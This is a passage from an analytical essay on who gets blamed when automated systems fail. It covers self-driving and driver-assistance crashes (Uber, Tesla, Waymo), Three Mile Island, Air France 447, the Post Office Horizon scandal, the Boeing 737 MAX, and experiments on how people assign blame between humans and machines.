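The NTSB says that it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Arizona's prosecutors had to decide whether to bring criminal charges. The county attorney for Tempe passed the case to another county because of a possible conflict of interest, and in March 2019 prosecutors there found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out that their letter gave no further reasons. In *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith said that the letter did not exonerate Uber or put its conduct beyond criticism.

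*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. It asks whether it is reasonable to expect anybody in her position to respond instantly. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash had been "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

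A plea bargain can't settle the long debate about who was responsible, though Gizmodo reported that this one had, and that the answer was the human. The judge had to deal only with Vasquez, and no criminal court heard the evidence against Uber. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no jury divided the fault between the company and its employee. Her husband and daughter also sued the city of Tempe over a brick pathway in the central reservation, which they said invited people to cross there. The city has since removed the pathway.

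### Deaths in Teslas using driver assistance

Vasquez had at least three weeks of training before she supervised a car alone. Tesla's customers do a similar job without a training course. Autopilot and the more capable product that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving are both Level 2 systems.

One public tally, compiled from news reports, court papers and government investigations, listed 65 deaths in crashes involving these systems up to October 2025. NHTSA's investigations or expert testimony had verified 54 of them, and NHTSA had determined that Full Self-Driving was on in two. The tally includes crashes in which the system was on but may not have been at fault, and without the number of miles driven, it can't be used to calculate a death rate. When Tesla announced what it called the first known Autopilot death in 2016, it compared one death in 130 million miles with one in every 94 million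 for all American vehicles. But a single death is far too few to establish a rate, and the national figure covers every kind of road and every age of car.

The tally may also miss deaths in which nobody outside the company could read the car's data. After Gao Yaning died in a Tesla in Hebei, China, in January 2016, local police held him responsible. Tesla said it couldn't tell whether Autopilot had been on, because the damaged car couldn't transmit its records. Chinese media later reported that his family had sent Tesla data from a memory card in the car, and that the company then admitted Autopilot had been on.

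Even with good data, official bodies have disagreed about how to explain a crash. In May 2016 a truck turned across a Florida highway in front of Joshua Brown's Tesla, which drove under the trailer and killed him. Neither he nor Autopilot braked. During the trip the car had alerted him 13 times that it could not detect his hands on the wheel, and he took an average of 16 seconds to respond. NHTSA found no defect in Autopilot, and its crash investigators held that Brown remained in charge of the car. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention, but that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him ignore the road for so long.

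A crash in Mountain View, California, five days after Herzberg's death, involved a clearer mistake by the machine. A Tesla on Autopilot steered left, sped up and hit a concrete barrier, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla said that Huang had a clear view of the barrier for five seconds and did nothing. The NTSB attributed the steering error to Autopilot's limitations, and Huang's failure to correct it to his overreliance on the system and his distraction, probably by a game on his phone. Tesla settled with his family in 2024.

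In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, California, and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter, and Newsday described this as probably the first US felony case against a motorist using a partly automated system. Stopping at red lights was the driver's job, so the charge didn't require anyone to decide whether the software had performed badly.

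#### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025, a civil jury divided fault for a crash between a driver and a company. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while his Tesla was travelling at about 62 mph. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

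The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver responsible for the rest. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla maintained that McGee alone was at fault because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. Its lawyers asked for a reversal later that month, as Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

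Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, lists the case as pending. The Chamber objects that the verdict would expand product liability law by requiring carmakers to add features that are not standard in the industry. This objection is serious if the jury held Tesla to a standard that no other manufacturer met, but a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

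About 82% of the award is punitive damages, which express blame, and the rest compensates the victims. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), from the legal advocacy group Washington Legal Foundation, opposes the punitive damages, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The group's counsel also stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The first point, if true, would be a good reason to strike out the punitive damages. The second is weaker, at least as a moral argument, because it assumes a fixed amount of blame, so that more for the driver means less for Tesla. Even if McGee was reckless to search for his phone, that would not make any of Tesla's decisions about Autopilot more careful.

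Few such disputes reach a verdict. Tesla settled further crash lawsuits in 2026, and a settlement normally pays the family without a public finding on fault. Criminal cases against drivers end in findings or pleas, so there will be more official conclusions against drivers than against manufacturers, regardless of what the software did.

#### The recall of 2023 and the investigation of 2026

Regulators now treat a driver's failure to watch the road as partly a design problem. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled nearly all its American cars with Autopilot, about two million. The stated defect was that the system's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla updated the software remotely, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

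This recall complicates the record premise, because a police report can describe an inattentive driver as misusing the car while a recall notice cites the same driver as evidence of a defect. Both can be accurate, since a manufacturer that knows its customers will stop watching the road can design the car with that in mind.

In 2026 NHTSA began an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million Teslas. At this stage of an investigation, the agency gathers evidence to decide whether to seek a recall. Opening this analysis does not mean the agency has found a defect.

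### When drivers blame the software

Some cases favour the record premise much more strongly. In 2026 a car crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and its driver blamed the software. Investigators said that the vehicle's data contradicted his account, and he now faces a charge of manslaughter. If the investigators are right, the software made no error for him to correct, and he caused the crash himself. Like any driver facing prison, he also had an obvious reason to blame the software.

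The driver in Texas has been charged but not convicted, and the car's data should be examined as carefully as the driver's conduct, because the manufacturer designs the recorder and often supplies the means of reading it. The Tempe investigation was more reassuring, since the car's records revealed the failures of Uber's software as well as contradicting Vasquez's account of the tablet. Defence experts in Texas should be able to examine the raw data as well as a summary.

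Two crashes in California in October 2026 are too recent to be evidence for either side. In one, the driver said that he had been asleep. In the other, a car killed a pedestrian on Interstate 80. Nobody has confirmed whether driver assistance was controlling either car at the time. The driver's statement doesn't settle this, because people also fall asleep in cars with no automation. Until investigators have the vehicles' data, any judgement about cause, blame or liability would be a guess.

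### Cause, blame and liability compared

For the other American crashes, the three questions have different answers.

| Crash | Cause | Blame | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida highway, 2016 | Truck driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention, with Autopilot's design contributing | NHTSA's crash investigators faulted Brown | Neither agency's findings decide it |
| Tempe, 2018 | Vasquez's distraction, with failures by Uber, Herzberg and the state contributing | Vasquez pleaded guilty; prosecutors did not charge Uber | Uber settled with the family |
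| Mountain View, 2018 | Autopilot's limitations, Huang's overreliance and his distraction | Tesla pointed to Huang's failure to act | Tesla settled with the family |
| Key Largo, 2019 | McGee's search for his phone; the jury also held Tesla partly responsible | About two-thirds to McGee and one-third to Tesla | Tesla owes about $243 million unless its appeal succeeds |
| Gardena, 2019 | Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and the driver did not stop it | Prosecutors charged the driver | The criminal charge does not decide who pays damages |
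| Katy, 2026 | Disputed; investigators say the data contradict the driver | Prosecutors charged the driver | The criminal charge does not decide who pays damages |

Every row lists a human error, as the record premise predicts. Several rows also list the manufacturer or developer, mostly under liability, where companies have paid for harms that criminal courts and investigators blamed mainly on drivers.

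But the table can't show that the machines were passive instruments. In Tempe and Mountain View, the software made a serious driving error and a person then failed to correct it. In Katy, if the data hold up, only the person erred. A tally of human errors counts all three crashes the same way. To learn anything about the machines, investigators would also have to record separately whether the software made a mistake and whether the person had a realistic chance to catch it.

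Uber's car was not designed as a Level 2 vehicle, but Uber's procedures gave Vasquez the duties of a Level 2 driver. A human with those duties is at fault in a crash almost by definition, because the rules have already made that person responsible for supervising the car when the trip begins. The exceptions are malfunctions that leave no time to react and crashes that another motorist causes.

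## Why the blame falls on the operator

People blamed operators for the failures of complicated machines long before there were self-driving cars. They did so after a nuclear accident in 1979, an airliner crash in 2009 and hundreds of cash shortfalls in British post offices. Some of these operators had made serious mistakes, but others had done nothing wrong.

Several factors make people more likely to blame the operator in such cases. Automation tends to leave people the tasks they do worst, and the operator is often the last person who could have prevented the harm. Managers and courts tend to assume that the machine works, and the company that made it is often among the first to explain what went wrong. If these factors have a strong effect, the record premise rests partly on undeserved verdicts against operators.

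### The job that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers who distrust operators still leave them every task the designers can't work out how to automate. She was writing about people who oversee industrial plants and fly aircraft. These operators mostly have to watch for faults and take over when one appears, and she argued that people are badly suited to both.

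Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Traditionally, operators had to write down readings in a log to stay alert, but Bainbridge argued that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

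Taking over is hard because skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a novice again. Emergencies also call for more skill than ordinary work. The operator needs to know what the process has been doing, too. People who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

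Bainbridge also doubted that a person could check a computer's decisions. If a company installs the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than people can, she argued, checking its decisions as it makes them is an "impossible task".

Researchers have since used driving simulators to test her claim about attention. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had volunteers watch for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. By the end they were detecting 30% fewer hazards than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and reacting more slowly. They also rated the work as demanding and stressful, so they were not simply relaxing. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a similar experiment in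 which 60 licensed drivers had to spot vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions. They succeeded at most about 88% of the time in the first ten minutes, and their accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the whole drive.

These results support a weaker claim than Bainbridge's. The volunteers' attention got worse within 40 minutes but did not disappear, so supervising a car isn't strictly impossible. But if thousands of people supervise cars every day, some will miss hazards even while trying to pay attention, and a few of those hazards will be deadly.

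*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long people take to resume control. On average, people took over faster in urgent situations, when they had already done it once in the same experiment, and when a sound or vibration alerted them. They were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something unrelated to driving. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on that analysis, warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that these averages hide much slower individuals, who are the most likely to crash. In most of the studies, the volunteers also knew that researchers were watching them, and the analysis covered how soon they took over rather than how well they then drove.

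Designers greatly influence how quickly drivers take back control. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links takeover alerts to takeover times about 65% shorter. Uber's test car in Tempe sounded its alarm too late to help.

Bainbridge addressed most of her remedies to designers and employers too. She suggested practice on simulators, a short period of manual control in every shift, and computers whose methods and speed a person can follow, even if this makes them less efficient. She thought nobody should build a plant that could fail disastrously within seconds if no reliable automatic response was possible. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of her paper's legacy, concludes that technology has become faster and more reliable but the ironies remain.

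Operators also prevent accidents. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) draws from Bainbridge the lesson that human variability is indispensable, although safety specialists often treat it as a liability. Investigators usually look into the faults that operators miss and seldom the ones they catch, so a list of accidents contains operators' failures but few of their successes.

### The last person who could have acted

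As in the crash survey, the last mistake before an accident is often the operator's. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that operators take the blame for failures they had little control over. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology instead, because once people have blamed the nearest operator, they can go on thinking of the machine as faultless. She says this may be accidental or intentional.

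One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a blockage accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out through it. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators, facing many alarms at once, thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

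A presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, "except for human failures". This is close to the record premise. But the control room had no direct gauge for some of the cooling water, so the operators had to judge its level from another tank, which was misleading because that tank stayed full. Managers had also known about the blockages for weeks and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing the valves. Elish accepts that the operators turned a fault into a serious accident, but she objects to considering their actions separately from their instruments and managers.

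Air France Flight 447 is a harder case for her, because its pilots had enough time and knowledge to save the aircraft. In 2009, over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers stopped providing their usual protection against a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The other tried to take over, but neither pilot could feel through his control stick what his colleague was doing.

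The angle between the wings and the oncoming air became so steep that the computer treated its measurement of the angle as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurement became valid again and the warning came back on. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators listed a combination of causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Much as Bainbridge would have, Elish attributes the pilots' confusion to their experience with automation. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft. She also criticizes how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a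 specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients overdoses, the press blamed the computer and many people sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests that timing mattered, because the public learned of the overdoses nearly two years after the first, and by then inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. The technician also couldn't have known about the fault, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose. At Three Mile Island, the operators knew something was wrong but lacked the information to correct it. The crew of Flight 447 had enough information but were badly prepared to use it.

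This comparison of what each operator could know and do is a better guide to blame than the crumple zone metaphor, which fits any case in which an operator gets blamed. MIT Technology Review, in an article about Elish's work, distinguishes between who deserves blame and who gets it. Her cases show that the two can differ, but not how often, because she chose them to illustrate the idea.

### The presumption that the machine works

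In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to use it. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible for it. Many paid from their own savings. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting, about 700 of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office itself.

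Some of the missing money had existed only in the software. In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls, and that the first version of the system was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by legislation, without requiring each person to appeal.

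The convictions for false accounting show how software can lead an operator to do wrong. Sub-postmasters could not start a new accounting period without accepting Horizon's figures, so some signed off accounts they knew were wrong in order to keep their branches open. Prosecutors could then point to a false statement with the sub-postmaster's name on it.

A change in the law made Horizon harder to challenge. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the requirement from 2000, just as Horizon was spreading through the branches. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

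Without this presumption, prosecutors might need an expert witness for every phone bill and till receipt. It also works fairly well for simple devices such as clocks, because their faults are usually obvious. But large programs can handle millions of transactions correctly and still get a few wrong under rare conditions. The defendant has to find evidence of such an error, even though the prosecutor or the supplier holds the logs.

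At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers argued that Horizon might have created the shortfall in her Surrey branch, and they had asked repeatedly for more data about the system. The jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her conviction was among the 39 that the Court of Appeal later quashed.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on replacing the presumption. The ministry asked whether courts should treat software-generated evidence differently from routine digital records, such as text messages and photographs. The call closed that April, and courts went on applying the presumption while the ministry considered the responses.

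Horizon matters to the record premise because its victims' convictions were part of the record for years. Anyone counting computer-related losses in 2010 would have found hundreds of cases in which a court had found a person dishonest and the machine had apparently worked correctly. The engineers who wrote the software and the executives and lawyers who trusted it were people too, but nobody could have learned of their part from the original verdicts, which blamed the wrong people and cleared a faulty system.

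### The maker's early account

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a single faulty sensor set off MCAS, a program that pushed the plane's nose down when it appeared too high. MCAS repeated the command as the pilots fought it. Boeing had not described the program in the pilots' manuals before the first crash.

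After Indonesian investigators published their preliminary findings on the Lion Air crash in November 2018, Boeing issued a statement pointing out that the crew on the aircraft's previous flight had dealt with the same fault by switching off the motor that MCAS was using. Boeing added that the investigators had not stated whether the crew on the flight that crashed had done this. The statement may have been accurate, but it invited readers to conclude that better pilots would have survived, even though the earlier crew also had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit.

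The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor. They were then flying too fast to move the tail surface by hand, and when they turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, acknowledged that MCAS had played a part in both crashes and that Boeing had to remove the risk. Later that month he told reporters that in some cases the pilots had not completely followed the procedures.

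Investigators gave a broader explanation of the Lion Air crash. The Indonesian authorities' final report listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's reliance on one sensor, its assumptions about how pilots would react and the missing information about MCAS, but also poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS without reproducing the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, with results he called catastrophic.

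The pilots did make mistakes. When Ethiopian investigators published their final findings in 2022 and attributed the crash to MCAS, the American and French agencies complained that the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Muilenburg's remark was therefore partly right about what happened, but it didn't explain why two crews had failed in similar ways within five months, which pointed to the aircraft.

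Manufacturers have an advantage in these early disputes because they understand the machine and often hold its data. They may also face lawsuits, which gives them a reason to emphasize the operator's role. The managers of the Three Mile Island plant were in the same position, and journalists relied partly on their press releases. A manufacturer's account can still be true, and in the Katy crash the driver's account seems to have been the unreliable one.

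### Experiments on how people assign blame

Experiments can test whether people blame a machine less when there is also a human to blame. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) had Americans read short stories about a fatal crash and rate each driver's blame and causal responsibility on 100-point scales. The two ratings were so similar that the researchers combined them. They added more experiments in the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2020).

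In one story, a self-driving car carrying a man called Hank rounds a bend on a mountain road, and a pedestrian is walking in its lane. The brakes fail, but the other lane is empty. The software keeps the car in its lane, Hank decides not to override it, and the car kills the pedestrian. The researchers called this a "missed intervention", because the main driver makes a mistake and the backup driver doesn't correct it. In a "bad intervention", the pedestrian is walking in the other lane. The main driver rightly goes straight on, but the backup driver overrides the main driver, swerves and kills the pedestrian. Other participants read versions in which Hank drove and the software was the backup, or in which there was only one driver.

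Participants blamed a human backup driver (83) and a machine backup driver (78) about equally in the bad interventions, where only the backup had made a mistake. In the missed interventions, where both drivers had made mistakes, participants blamed humans and machines unequally.

| Main driver | Backup driver | Blame on the human | Blame on the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 76 | 36 |
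| Human | Machine | 73 | 49 |
| Machine | Human | 70 | 60 |
| Machine | None | 33 | 76 |

A machine received 76 points when it drove alone, 60 for the same decision when a human was supervising, and 49 when it was only the backup for a human driver. A Tesla on Autopilot corresponds to the supervised machine, so the 16-point drop is the relevant one for the crashes in Florida and California. Humans' scores fell less, from 76 points when driving alone to 70 when supervising a machine. Even a passenger with no way to intervene received 33.

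Another experiment rules out the simple explanation that two drivers just divide the blame between them. Some participants read about a car with two programs, one driving and one as backup. The main program received about 68 points when its backup was another program but only 57 when its backup was a human, although it had done the same thing in both cases. Participants also rated the humans and the machines as equally competent, so they were not excusing the machine for being less able.

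The effect may be small in the general population. In stories that looked like newspaper articles, 375 participants gave the human about 11 more points than the machine. When the researchers repeated this with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap shrank to 2.6 points, although the human still got more points in 33 of 40 demographic groups. Neither experiment included a car driving alone, so they can't show whether the machine's discount also shrank. The evidence was also weaker for stories in which either choice would have killed somebody. For those stories, the 2018 version reported no reliable difference between human and machine, and the 2020 version, with a smaller sample, reported a difference of 3.6 points.

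The stories also differ from most real crashes in that Hank knows about the danger and decides to do nothing, whereas a real supervisor has usually failed to notice it. Participants therefore had good reason to blame Hank heavily, but his presence was not a good reason to blame the software less.

Awad and colleagues feared that juries would share this tendency and put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve their cars. The Key Largo verdict partly supports their prediction. The jury put most of the fault on the driver, as the experiments would suggest, but it also awarded punitive damages against Tesla.

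Other studies have found that people blame manufacturers more as machines do more of the driving. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) summarizes several of them. In 2016 Jamy Li and colleagues found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous car caused a crash than when a human driver did. In 2023 Siming Zhai and colleagues found that people assigned less responsibility to humans at higher levels of automation, partly because they thought the humans had less control. This fits the idea that blame follows control. But in 2024 Zhai's group found that people still assigned some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee the danger. The main result of a 2022 study by Niek Beckers and colleagues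 is its title, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*.

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan. They asked them to imagine an ambulance that needed nobody to touch the wheel or pedals, and to say who would be most responsible if it crashed. On an ordinary trip, 21 chose the crew on board, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. The answers hardly changed for an emergency trip. The respondents would be riding in the ambulance themselves, so they weren't simply shifting blame to somebody else. However, the survey was small and did not specify how the crash happened or whether the crew could have intervened. The respondents may have been describing their sense of professional duty. One said they would refuse to use the system if the driver could be held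 responsible for its crashes.

### When the operator deserves the blame

One reply is that watching the machine was the operator's job. Pilots are licensed, safety drivers are paid, and Tesla owners have read warnings to keep their eyes on the road. They accepted the duty knowing that the machine could fail, and other people's lives depended on them. Blaming them is also useful, because a driver who expects to be held responsible for a crash has another reason to watch the road. Blame has no such effect on software. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable when machines can't be.

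This reply is strongest when the operator stopped trying to pay attention. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to someone who is trying to concentrate. It doesn't excuse a safety driver who streams a television show, or a motorist who searches the floor for a dropped phone. A supervisor who notices their concentration slipping can also stop the car and take a break.

The reply is much weaker for the 737 MAX pilots, who before the first crash had no description of the program they had to counteract. It doesn't apply to the sub-postmasters, because they weren't hired to find errors in Horizon and had no way to find them.

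Blaming the operator can be convenient for the company even when the operator was negligent, so showing that someone benefits from the accusation doesn't refute it. Evidence about the operator's situation helps in judging whether the blame is deserved.

The most informative evidence about whether an operator is at fault comes from putting other people in the same position. Safety researchers call this the substitution test. If most trained people would have made the same mistake, the problem probably lies in the task. Boeing's test pilot provided such evidence before either MAX crash. In Tempe, by contrast, the NTSB thought an attentive driver would have had time to respond.

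Phone records, cameras and alarm logs can then show whether the operator chose to look away or was watching and missed something, and what the machine was displaying at the time. Flight 447 is a difficult case partly because its records support both sides. They show that a pilot pulled the nose up for no good reason, and that a warning came on when he did the right thing.

A company's own files are evidence about its share of the blame. Earlier complaints, test results and warnings from engineers show what the company knew and whether it acted. This evidence may leave the operator's blame unchanged.

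Comparing many operators' cases can reveal a fault that is invisible in a single case. One sub-postmaster with a shortfall might be a thief, but when hundreds of people with clean records report unexplained shortfalls after the same software arrives, a bug is much more likely. Many sub-postmasters remember the Post Office's helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having the problem, so they went to court without knowing that others were having it too.

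## Crashes of cars with no one at the wheel

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat who could get distracted or be blamed for a crash. If human error explains these cars' crashes too, someone else must have made the error, such as another motorist, a pedestrian, a passenger, a remote worker or an engineer.

Most of the usable American evidence concerns Waymo. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles their cars drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Without the mileage, nobody can calculate a company's crash rate.

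### What happens in Waymo's serious crashes

Between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, Waymo reported 78 crashes of driverless cars that injured somebody or set off an airbag. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* sorts these crashes by what happened, based on the company's accounts.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
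| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Another vehicle or a cyclist hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or a traffic light. In 13 it was moving, in six it was yielding, and in four it had stopped for a passenger. In the remaining one, a speeding car hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In other crashes, drivers turned left across a Waymo's path or drifted into its lane. One SUV driver cut in front of a Waymo and then reversed into it twice, apparently on purpose.

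In one unclear case, a Waymo stopped in a crosswalk in Palo Alto, and a cyclist crossing against a red light ran into its side. In another, a Waymo in Phoenix braked for a dog, and a vehicle hit it from behind.

The most disputed of these crashes happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her primary school, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claims that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, by its own model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison seems to assume that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph, but a careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school while parents were dropping off children. The speed limit there was 25 mph,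 but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. NHTSA opened an investigation that covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools.

An earlier review, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, covered 45 crashes from February to August 2025 and reached a similar result. Of the 41 that involved a driving mistake, 37 seemed to be mostly or entirely the fault of other people on the road. The remaining four were less clear. In three of them, another vehicle scraped a Waymo while passing it, and in one, several cars ran into each other after a Waymo braked for a cat. The other four of the 45 crashes involved no driving mistake. In three of these, a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter. The fourth, arguably the clearest case of a fault on Waymo's side, was a mechanical failure in which a front wheel came off a moving Waymo in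 Austin, Texas.

Both reviews depend on Waymo's own descriptions. This matters little when the company reports that a car hit a Waymo at a red light, because the other driver, the police and the insurers could contradict a false report, but it matters more when the company explains why the Waymo stopped. In one report, Waymo wrote that its car had stopped after detecting a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", and the reviewers suspected there was no such vehicle. In another, a Waymo started to move, then stopped again with its hazard lights on, and the company did not explain why.

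Even if every description is accurate, other people will cause a large share of any careful driver's crashes, whether the driver is a person or a machine. Suppose an average driver would have 100 serious crashes over some very long distance and be at fault in 50 of them, with other people at fault in the rest. A driver who makes a tenth as many mistakes would cause only five crashes in the same traffic but would still have about 50 caused by others, so other people would be at fault in 91% of the careful driver's crashes. The high share of Waymo's crashes caused by other people is therefore good evidence that its software drives well, but not that software can't cause a crash.

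### How traffic rules decide who is at fault

Police in Denver applied the rule that drivers must keep a safe distance. The rule is sensible, since the driver behind is usually the one who can prevent the collision. But it also means a car that stops for no good reason will seldom be officially at fault when somebody hits it from behind.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2025 shows how much this can leave out. On a rainy Saturday morning, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo had not cleared that car for freeways, so the car stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles came down the ramp and drove around it. The driver of a Honda SUV then tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup swerved, broke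 through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

Nothing touched the Waymo, and an investigator who had to choose one critical reason for the crash would probably choose the Honda driver's attempt to get past it. That choice would be defensible, because four other drivers had managed to get past. But if Hart and Honoré are right that people pick out whatever was abnormal as the cause, a car stopped in a freeway lane is an obvious candidate. It was there because of an error in Waymo's routing, which did not involve any motorist.

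Waymo's safety statistics also leave out this kind of crash. When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it counts only crashes in which something hit the Waymo, so a stationary Waymo that causes two other vehicles to collide doesn't affect the comparison. The company's reason is fair, since police records don't list vehicles that nobody hit, and counting them only for Waymo would make its cars look worse than they are.

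Some stops are harder to judge. In one of the 78 crashes, a vehicle hit a Waymo that was standing in a no-stopping zone. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on Uber's case, told Understanding AI that one could ask whether the stop was lawful or "would a taxi stop here?" Taxi drivers often stop illegally to let people out, so a Waymo that does so is breaking the rules as they do. Human drivers rarely stop the way a Waymo in Miami reportedly did in March 2026, when it reached the edge of the area it was allowed to drive in, braked abruptly across a highway entrance ramp and stayed there for 45 minutes until somebody towed it.

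Other drivers seem to run into Waymo's cars less often than they run into ordinary cars, which suggests that Waymo's cars don't often stop dangerously. IIHS found that other vehicles hit automated cars from behind at a rate 40% lower than they hit cars with human drivers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record*. Bad stops do happen, but they can't be frequent enough to outweigh whatever else makes these cars less likely to be hit from behind.

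### Crash rates compared with human drivers

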